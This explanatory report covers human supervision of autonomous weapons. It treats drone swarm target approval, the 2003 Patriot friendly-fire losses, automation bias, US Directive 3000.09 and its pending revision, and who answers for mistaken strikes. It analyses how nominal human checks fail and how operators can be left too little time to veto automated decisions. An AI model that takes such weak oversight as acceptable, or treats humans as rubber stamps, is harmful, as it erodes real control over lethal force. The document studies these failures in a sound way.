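Suppose the software proposes 96 targets and five are wrong. An operator who checks each one for 10 seconds might catch four of the errors, while one who checks in batches might catch two. If the operator approves only an area, nobody sees the proposed targets, so all five mistaken strikes go ahead. These numbers are invented, and automation bias could narrow the difference between the three methods.

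The length of the window matters most when the operator approves an area. If civilian vehicles enter at random, on average one every 30 minutes, the chance that at least one enters within *t* minutes is 1 − e<sup>−*t*/30</sup>, or about 15 per cent for a five-minute window and 86 per cent for an hour. A check that was sound at launch can therefore become nearly useless if the drones search for long enough.

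Area approval can also cover far more than one type of vehicle. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) relays a New Scientist report about a Ukrainian test two years earlier. A senior figure in the defence industry said that the drones had orders to destroy anything in a given area. No recognition software screened out civilians, so avoiding attacks on them depended on the area being empty of civilians and staying that way.

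The last row of the table concerns errors of omission. Russian forces have painted trucks with zebra stripes, and Todd Humphreys, an aerospace expert at the University of Texas, says in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that the paint makes them unlike the images in the software's training data. A person would easily recognize the trucks. But an operator who looks only at objects the software has flagged will not see them, and every drone with the same software may miss them. The Pasika operator avoids this problem by looking for targets directly, which takes longer than approving a list.

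### Arguments for and against more autonomy

Supporters of autonomy cite the shortage of pilots and the pace of fighting at the front. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) lists the possible gains as less reliance on operators, a way around jamming, target identification that is less constrained by human limits, and faster decisions. Kupriienko argues that people can coordinate with only a few others at a time, while computers can manage hundreds of interactions. He wants to relieve operators of micromanagement but keep them responsible.

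Recent communication failures strengthen the argument. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that new speed limits on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, affected Ukrainian crews in November, including those who intercept Russian drones. After three days, every mission that used the service had reportedly failed. The crews' shared link failed without any enemy jamming. Drones that could finish the task without the service would have kept flying, although interceptors attacking aircraft are less likely to hit the wrong target than drones attacking a road.

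Opponents accept that autonomy can be faster but argue that deciding whom to attack requires human judgement. A United Nations expert group has concluded that complying with the laws of war requires human judgement and control, according to Tom's Hardware. Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that a human is always "firmly in control" of Ukrainian drone strikes.

Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy told RFE/RL that software trained to find military buses should not classify school buses as military ones. But if developers make the software stricter, striped paint may be enough to hide a truck. Making it more tolerant means it will accept more vehicles that only resemble the target, and faster processors do not remove this trade-off.

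The type of target affects how serious the problem is. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* describes recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers as very achievable, because they look unlike anything else the drone is likely to see. Both armies also use civilian vehicles, which a drone could hardly identify as military unless it saw uniformed soldiers get in. An order to attack only howitzers in an area is therefore much easier to justify than one that includes vans.

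Kupriienko compares a swarm's task to a "kill box", a military term for an area in which forces may attack without further approval. He says the person who assigns the task must make sure that no civilians are there and remains responsible, as with Grad rockets or other artillery. Investigators would then have someone to question, and a drone that looks for a tank may well do less harm than a salvo of unguided rockets.

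But a rocket lands soon after launch, while a swarm may search for much longer, so the commander's knowledge of the area goes out of date. Rockets also scatter around their aim point, whereas a swarm that misclassifies buses as military vehicles will target them across the whole area and may send a second drone if the first one misses. The comparison is weakest when the swarm replaces a pilot who had a working video link and could have recognised the bus and turned away.

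## Patriot missile batteries in 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air defence missile system, is the best-documented case of people supervising a weapon that works faster than they can check, although it is not a drone swarm. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries stopped several Iraqi missiles but also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The investigations make it possible to separate the software's errors from the crews' failure to question them.

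### From radar track to launch

Two operators watch the screen in a Patriot battery's control station. According to *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, when the radar detects an object, software compares its flight profile, point of origin and compliance with airspace rules against stored criteria. The battery also sends a coded radio signal, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The software then classifies the object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (which homes in on radars), and displays the corresponding symbol.

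As with software that recognises vehicles, tightening these criteria makes the system mistake fewer friendly aircraft for threats but miss more real threats.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how operators control when the Patriot system fires. Hawley is a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with air defence systems. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

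Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower and far more crowded airspace, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991 because those engagements were too fast and complex for a person to control each step. Hawley says the Army then came to trust the mode too much.

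The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. In automatic mode, operators have only a few seconds to veto a launch, according to *Meaning-less Human Control*.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. At 02:48 local time, the Tornado was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent towards a base in Kuwait. The software of a nearby Patriot battery displayed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The aircraft did not answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, and the battery's crew fired. Their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

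The software misclassified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because the aircraft fitted its criteria, which covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

The crew wrongly accepted that classification. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. They also followed the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. A person made the final decision but had little information that the software lacked.

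A working IFF transponder would have prevented the missile launch. Ground staff had checked it before the flight, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. It had probably lost power, and the cockpit did not always show this failure. The aircrew had a procedure for returning without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew about the fault.

The battery also had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely. But if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the codes would not have helped.

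### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, units left the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Ten days later, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the system fired within seconds and killed the pilot of an F/A-18 returning from a mission over Baghdad. With the precaution in place, bringing the launchers to ready let the system fire without a further order, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

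Accounts differ on what the software got wrong. Hawley says radar interference created a false missile track, and that the Patriot missile flew towards it, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, says the software misclassified the jet itself. According to US Central Command, in a news report in the AI Incident Database, the battery misidentified the jet as a missile and alerted a coordination centre, which made the same mistake.

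The difference affects which check could have worked. An early-warning aircraft was already tracking the F/A-18s as friendly, so if the software had mislabelled one of them, comparing the two tracks would have exposed the error. If the track was false, there may have been no aircraft at that position to identify, and the crew would have needed another sensor to check that nothing was there.

CNA also describes a supervision error, in which the operator gave the order without examining the track and had not been following the available data on friendly aircraft. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile, which Hawley considers unfair hindsight.

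The British inquiry and CNA identify similar gaps in the two cases:

| Safeguard | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Transponder failed, and the battery had no Mode 1 codes | Early-warning aircraft had the jets as friendly, but Patriot had them as unknown |
| Contact with other units | Communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery | Nobody matched the two sets of tracks, and the unit did not consult higher command about the engagement |
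| Training | Generic threats, with little on false alarms | Little emphasis on following friendly aircraft or comparing data |
| Airspace planning | The return route did not take account of where the batteries were | Planners had set up no safe corridors for returning aircraft |

These gaps extended beyond the two crews. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. It also found that air defence systems shared far less data than people assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone".

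### Two wrong engagements out of eleven

The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. The batteries engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success. They left another six alone because of where those missiles were expected to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

The batteries made 11 engagements, including the two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were wrong. With so few cases, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 52 per cent. The count leaves out a third incident, in which a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

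Measured against the traffic, the errors look much rarer. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one for every 20,500. Both figures are correct, and the gap between them comes from the huge number of friendly aircraft compared with enemy missiles. If *q* is the chance that a battery wrongly engages an aircraft during a sortie, the expected share of wrong engagements is roughly:

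41,000*q* / (41,000*q* + 9)

A system can be right about almost every aircraft and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it fires. With *q* at 1 in 20,500, the share of wrong engagements is 2/11, or 18 per cent. If *q* were five times as high, at 1 in 4,100, more than half of all engagements would be wrong, although each aircraft would still have a 99.98 per cent chance of being safe from its own side's missiles.

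An operator who sees a missile symbol needs to know how often such symbols turn out to be real missiles. Crews trained to trust the system were probably thinking of its overall reliability, which was very high.

### Automation bias and loss of practice

When Hawley's laboratory began studying the losses, an Army general described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People find it hard to stay alert when a system is almost always right, and automation bias leads them to check it less.

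In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those working without it. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. The students had the correct readings in front of them, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have had to get better information from other units.

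Loss of practice is a different problem, because a person who distrusts the machine may no longer know what to do instead. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly well by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Those tasks resemble a Patriot operator's job more than flying by hand does.

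The pilots had built up these skills before automation took over much of the work, but many Patriot operators may never have had them. Hawley reports that the Army cut its crews' training and experience level after 1991. According to *Meaning-less Human Control*, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to fire on the Tornado.

### When a human check adds safety

People have concluded from these losses that a formally required human check can add very little. *Meaning-less Human Control* argues that automation has left operators with a small but very difficult role, and that blaming "human error" hides this. Hawley says that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

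The study's account of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 supports this view. An Iranian crew shot down the airliner over Tehran in 2020, killing 176 people. Their system was probably in manual mode, but they had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data, had been warned of incoming cruise missiles and could not reach their commanders. Requiring a person to fire the missile gave that person no way to discover the mistake.

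The other lesson is that trained people can prevent such errors if they have time and independent information. The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training to make it possible. The British inquiry thought that a better picture of the surrounding airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. This judgement was not tested, but it is plausible because other units had information that the battery lacked.

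People can also reject correct information, so more human control is not enough by itself. In 1988, the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* disregarded correct altitude data from their own system and shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board.

A crew checking alarms must also avoid rejecting real ones. Suppose a crew in 2003 had rejected half of the false alarms but also one in ten of the real ones. On average, they would have saved one of the two aircraft and let through 0.9 of the nine missiles. With independent information, they might have rejected nine in ten false alarms and only one in a hundred real ones, saving 1.8 aircraft and letting through 0.09 missiles on average. These rejection rates are invented, but they illustrate how better information can reduce both kinds of error without giving the crew more authority.

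CNA argues that people can also exercise control before anyone has to decide whether to fire. Planners could have placed the batteries elsewhere or reserved corridors for returning aircraft, and they would have had more than a minute to make those decisions. A corridor protects an aircraft even if its transponder fails, provided the battery crews know where the corridor is.

### What changed afterwards

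The first remedy, putting launchers on standby, failed within days. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. They did not fire again during the invasion, but no more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never really tested. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile arrives. Requiring approval therefore protects friendly aircraft at the risk of letting a missile through. The rule was still in force when he wrote in 2017.

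The Army also increased oversight of firing decisions. It began using incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But it did not make training much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient.

Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. This suggests that the changes did not solve the problem, but he gives no incident rates from before and after them, so the changes may still have made such incidents less common.

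The British remedies dealt with a more specific fault, the failure of an aircraft's IFF. The head of the air force's Strike Command recommended that controllers check every aircraft's IFF after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warnings cover every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations in 2004.

Some of the same gaps appeared in 2024, when the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. The Navy found that the crew had trained too little with the rest of the ship's group and did not challenge each other forcefully enough (Mishra, 2025, *US Navy releases reports on operational mishaps involving USS Truman*). The Houthi missiles and drones they were watching for often flew low and fast, much like a returning aircraft.

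### Automatic defences against drone swarms

Supervisors have even less time with the short-range guns and missiles that protect ships and bases. According to *Meaning-less Human Control*, many of these weapons take about six seconds in automatic mode to engage a target after detecting it. When many drones arrive together, a supervisor has to divide the available time between them, much like an operator approving many strikes.

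If drones flying at 50 metres per second come into view 3 kilometres away, the defenders have 60 seconds. A gun that needs six seconds per drone can engage ten. If an operator spends five seconds checking each drone before the gun turns to it, each engagement takes 11 seconds and the gun can engage only five.

Much of that loss is avoidable. If the operator checks the next drone while the gun fires at the current one, only the first check delays the gun, and the gun can still engage nine drones in a minute. Three guns could engage 30 drones in a minute, but one operator could check no more than 12.

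The case for automatic fire is strongest during a mass attack, because most of what the radar detects is hostile. If the software mistakes 1 per cent of friendly aircraft for threats, it would make an average of 0.05 such mistakes during an attack by 200 drones with five friendly aircraft nearby. On a quiet day with 500 friendly flights, it would make an average of five, and every alarm would be false. Hawley also accepts a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, where operators who insisted on checking everything could be overwhelmed. The danger is leaving the automatic mode on after the attack ends, or using it before one begins.

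A camera can provide some of the independent information that the Patriot crews lacked. The manufacturer of Crotale, a short-range missile system, says that its infrared camera lets operators distinguish a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, which they cannot do using a radar symbol. But someone still has to look at the picture, and six seconds leaves little time for that.

Public evidence on how often current defences make mistakes comes mostly from individual losses. In early December 2026, the US military was investigating whether friendly fire had brought down an F-16 over the Strait of Hormuz, but it had not ruled out enemy fire or a mechanical fault. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* quotes an official who said near misses between friendly forces had been common there because aircraft have to get close to the drones and missiles they are trying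 to stop.

Human pilots make the same kind of error. Earlier in 2026, a Kuwaiti fighter shot down three American F-15s by mistake, according to Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*. Such cases cannot show whether automatic defences are more accurate than people. To compare them, armed forces would have to publish how many friendly aircraft each kind of defence tracked, how many it wrongly identified as hostile, and how many of those mistakes someone caught before firing.

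## United States rules on autonomous weapons and who answers for errors

The Pentagon's main policy on weapons that can fire without an operator's approval, such as Patriot in automatic mode, is its directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09*. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In June 2026, President Trump ordered another revision.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

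The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", according to the text quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Some weapons from earlier cases would fit these categories as follows:

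| Category | Who selects the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | An FPV drone that homes in on a tank its pilot has marked |
| Autonomous, operator-supervised | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | Patriot in automatic mode |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | The weapon | A Russian V2U with no modem |

The central rule is that every such weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". Just Security notes that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said this vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how forces use the weapon. A gun that protects a ship from missiles on the open sea may need less human judgement per shot than a drone hunting lorries on a busy road.

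The directive is also meant to make unintended attacks rarer and less harmful. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists human error, poor interaction between people and machines, lost communications, coding errors and cyberattacks among the causes of failure. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous drone that loses contact with its operator may continue towards the target an operator selected, but may not choose another.

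Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before forces receive them. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt.
- So are supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, if they target objects and not people.
- Supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles in the same way are exempt too.
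- The last exemption is for non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons used against equipment, such as jammers.

A supervised system like Patriot could be exempt from the review when it defends a base, although it would still need testing. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

The 2023 revision created a working group to support these reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon when asked later that year. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many weapons officials have examined or rejected.

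### No rule that a human must be in the loop

The directive allows weapons that do not wait for a person, and it sets out how officials can approve them. Many people mistakenly believe that it requires a human in the loop, and the Pentagon has encouraged this belief. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

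Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that it did not prohibit developing any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. Commanders can exercise judgement before launch by deciding where, when and against what to release a weapon. The reviewers decide whether that is enough for a particular weapon.

The official may have been describing current practice. Just Security interprets the policy as not currently authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but adds that the Pentagon has not directly said it has none in use. The American company Anduril makes Altius drones that can recognise targets and coordinate attacks, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision. Removing that step would probably require a senior review, but would not in itself violate the directive.

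A swarm can also change category during a mission. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm to attack a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The swarm counts as semi-autonomous because an operator selected that formation. The tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, they may be selecting targets themselves, even though nobody has changed their software.

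A different problem, according to CSIS, is that people usually apply the definition only to the drone. If software at headquarters selects a lorry and sends its coordinates to a simple drone, the drone only follows an order. CSIS wants the directive to cover that software too.

### The Anthropic dispute and the April doctrine

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies supplying AI to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of it. Anthropic refused to remove contract safeguards against using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

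Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. A US appeals court has since upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline carried by C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). In November, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, repeated that he considered Anthropic a national security risk, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*.

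The two sides disagreed partly about who should set the limits. A supplier may know its software's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and it can use a contract to forbid uses that the directive would allow. But a company does not answer to voters, and it could forbid forces that depend on its software from using it in an operation their government considers lawful. Tests of how often the software selects the wrong target could settle whether it is reliable enough, but not who should decide how many errors are acceptable.

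In April, the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine, the guidance on how US forces choose what to attack. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg reporters read it, and NDTV carried their account. The doctrine says present systems have a human in the loop and envisions future ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". This is a forecast, and such weapons would still have to meet the directive's requirements. The doctrine also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight.

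### The order to rewrite the directive

Michael told a Senate hearing in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited new threats and lessons from the war with Iran. On 5 June, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that.

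The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has no link to an operator, so a strict reading would rule out weapons like the later V2Us. A looser reading might accept limits that people set before launch as sufficient control. The memorandum does not specify which reading applies to weapons.

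It also makes commanders accountable at every level, but that passage concerns censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, and does not settle who answers for a mistaken strike. Another provision requires that no company be able to disable or materially change an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's approval.

Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether 90 days left enough time to study the risks to American troops (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The first question on his list was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026).

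The deadline passed on 3 September, and as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive. It may have issued one without releasing it, as it did with the April doctrine, but the 2023 version is the latest known to the public.

The Pentagon is setting up a new command for autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the start date for the command's initial operations. The Pentagon plans to propose a commander by 7 January.

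Oversight staff have not grown at the same pace. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April. The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems once forces were using them, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Not all ten projects were weapons, and some were at an early stage.

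### What Congress proposed

The Pentagon can change or waive its own directive, while a law would bind it until Congress changed that law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would require such weapons to:

- allow operators to supervise them, intervene and end an attack
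- have fail-safes that permit manual control
- give operators enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic used to select targets.

The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses and ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It keeps the undefined phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Like the directive, it accepts that some weapons will select targets, and it urges the Pentagon to make the most of autonomy.

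A stop command needs a working link, so the requirement to allow supervision could conflict with using autonomy to overcome jamming. The rule would prevent far more judgement errors if it required the drone to hold its fire once it lost contact, but then jamming could stop the attack.

A separate bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin contained a clearer test, under which some AI weapons would have to show error rates no higher than those of trained human operators, according to Just Security. In early tests, Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, correctly identified 60 per cent of tanks while human analysts identified 84 per cent, so it would have failed such a test. The result would also depend on the conditions, since Maven's accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. As with guided strike drones, software that errs no more often than a person could still cause more wrong strikes if it makes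 more attacks.

The House passed its version of the FY 2027 defence policy bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. It would create a programme for reporting AI incidents. An earlier House draft lacked the Senate's rules on human oversight, according to the advocacy group ARI's *Senate NDAA draft strengthens human oversight of autonomous weapons*. A week before the House vote, the Senate failed in a 50–46 vote to start debate on its bill because Democrats objected to military action against Iran and the level of spending.

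Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain, with Republicans trying to finish their work before they lost control. Congress had not passed a final version by early December. If it never does, the Senate's rules on supervision and records will have no legal force.

### A swarm strikes a civilian lorry

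Suppose a US commander approves an area for one hour and sends six drones to destroy enemy supply lorries there. One drone hits a civilian lorry and kills the driver.

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks aimed at civilians and requires attackers to do what is feasible to check their targets. A mistake is not automatically a crime, because a war crime usually requires intent, or in some courts recklessness. Military discipline can also punish carelessness, for example as dereliction of duty. What investigators could hold each person or body to depends on how the drones were controlled:

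| | Remote control | Pre-programmed | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Choosing the lorry and not turning away | Loading and checking the right plan | Setting the right limits, and stopping the attack if there was time and a link |
| Commander | The order, the crew's training and the rules they followed | Approving coordinates on good, recent information | Releasing this software, in this area, for this long |
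| Programmer | A display or control fault that misled the pilot | A fault that sent the drone to the wrong place | A recognition fault, especially one they knew about |
| Maker | Defective equipment | Defective equipment or planning software | Defective recognition software, or false claims about its accuracy |
| State | The conduct of its forces | The conduct of its forces | The conduct of its forces |

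Under remote control, investigators can start with the pilot's decision and ask what the pilot saw and whether a careful pilot would have waited. Under pre-programming, nobody may have seen the lorry. Typing the wrong coordinates is a set-up error. If the coordinates were right but the lorry drove up after launch, investigators would ask whether the commander should have expected traffic.

With autonomous drones, more depends on the commander. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine fits autonomous drones poorly because a drone is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. But investigators can still examine whether the commander's own decision to release the swarm was reckless or careless.

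A programmer is unlikely to face criminal charges for an honest mistake made years before the strike. Charges would be more likely if the programmer had deliberately included civilian lorries among the targets, or had hidden test results showing that the software confused them with military ones.

The driver's family would have trouble suing the maker in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military suppliers from design claims if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned of known dangers. Courts have also barred claims that arise from combat. After the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, victims' families sued the US government and makers of the ship's air defence system. An appeals court rejected both sets of claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

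Autonomy changes the state's legal position least, because a country answers under international law for what its armed forces do, whether a pilot or a program selected the target. It may still argue that a reasonable mistake broke no rule. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed when a US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, without accepting legal liability. The settlement did not establish which person or decision was at fault.

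### The argument that nobody is responsible

*Killer Robots* (2007), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, argues that using autonomous weapons would be wrong because they can cause wrongful deaths for which no one can fairly be held responsible. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for such deaths. He argues that the programmer is not responsible if the buyer knew the machine might choose badly, or if the programmer could not have predicted its choices. He also argues that the commander cannot fairly be held responsible for choices that nobody could predict or control, and that the machine cannot be held responsible because it cannot suffer punishment.

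Human Rights Watch made a similar argument on legal grounds in *Mind the Gap* (2015) and called for a ban. It said that prosecutors would struggle to prove intent, that command responsibility would not apply, and that legal immunity and cost would keep most victims from suing.

The usual reply is that people remain responsible because they decide to use the weapon. Just Security's article on civilian protection states that command responsibility, state responsibility and, where it applies, individual criminal responsibility continue when forces use AI but may be harder to enforce. The official quoted by NOTUS says the operator and the chain of command are responsible, and the April doctrine also keeps commanders responsible for attacks in their area.

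Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "responsible". A commander can have a duty to answer for a strike without deserving blame for it, and a state can owe compensation when no individual has committed a crime. Sparrow's argument is about who can fairly be blamed for a particular death, so a rule that holds the commander responsible does not refute it.

A commander can foresee the risk of a mistake without foreseeing the particular mistake. Suppose 40 civilian lorries cross the area during an hour-long mission, and the software has a one in 200 chance of mistaking each for a military lorry, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.995<sup>40</sup>, or about 18 per cent. Over ten such missions, it is about 87 per cent. A commander who had these figures and released the swarm ten times could not have known which driver would be attacked,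 but accepted that a civilian probably would be.

This answer holds only if someone measured the error rate in similar conditions and told the commander. If nobody did, responsibility shifts towards the people who approved the weapon without that test. Sparrow's argument is strongest against a machine that learns in ways nobody can test beforehand, and weaker against a swarm with fixed software, a known error rate and a defined area.

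Accountability can also fail when people are in control throughout. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after people had watched the targeted car for about eight hours. The Air Force's inspector general found mistakes but no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, involved AI at an earlier stage. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. One account in Small Wars Journal attributes the strike to outdated information in Maven, since the school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. More recent reporting cited by Just Security indicates that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If both accounts are right, the people who maintained the data, the people who built the system and the commanders all contributed to the error. As of November, the Pentagon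 had not released its findings.

### When the operator takes the blame

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, describes the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on a human operator who was nominally in charge but may have had little real control. This protects the system's reputation and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

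The Patriot crews partly faced this problem, because they had only seconds to question software they had been trained to trust. Suppose the operator in the lorry case has six seconds to veto each strike and sees only a symbol marked "military lorry". The record would accurately show that the operator let the strike happen, but blaming them would be unfair unless they had a reason to doubt the symbol and enough time to act.

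Sparrow worries that nobody will be held responsible for an error, while Elish worries that the wrong person will be. Both can happen after the same strike if investigators discipline a junior operator and never examine who set a six-second limit for vetoing it. It would be fairer to assign responsibility according to how much control each person had. Investigators would ask who had the information, time and authority to prevent the error, and would also consider the people who designed the operator's job. After the Orlando light show, investigators found fault with both the pilot's set-up and the company's lack of a second check.

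### What logs and limits can do

Investigators could use good logs to work out which kind of error killed the lorry driver. If the drone left the approved area, they would look for a technical fault. If the area in the drone's memory differed from the one the commander approved, someone loaded it wrongly. If the drone had the right area and stayed inside it, but the software marked the lorry as military, they would examine the recognition software, its testing and the decision to use it there.

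The log would need to contain the software version, the limits and who set them, the images used to select the target, and the state of the link. To protect operators from unfair blame, it should also record what they saw and how long they had to respond. A log that recorded only "approved" would help create the crumple zone Elish describes.

Many strike drones destroy their logs when they explode. They can transmit the logs first, but not through heavy jamming. Recognition software may also record a score, such as 0.93 for "military lorry", that does not show why the software was wrong. If the military keeps the log secret, the driver's family may learn nothing from it.

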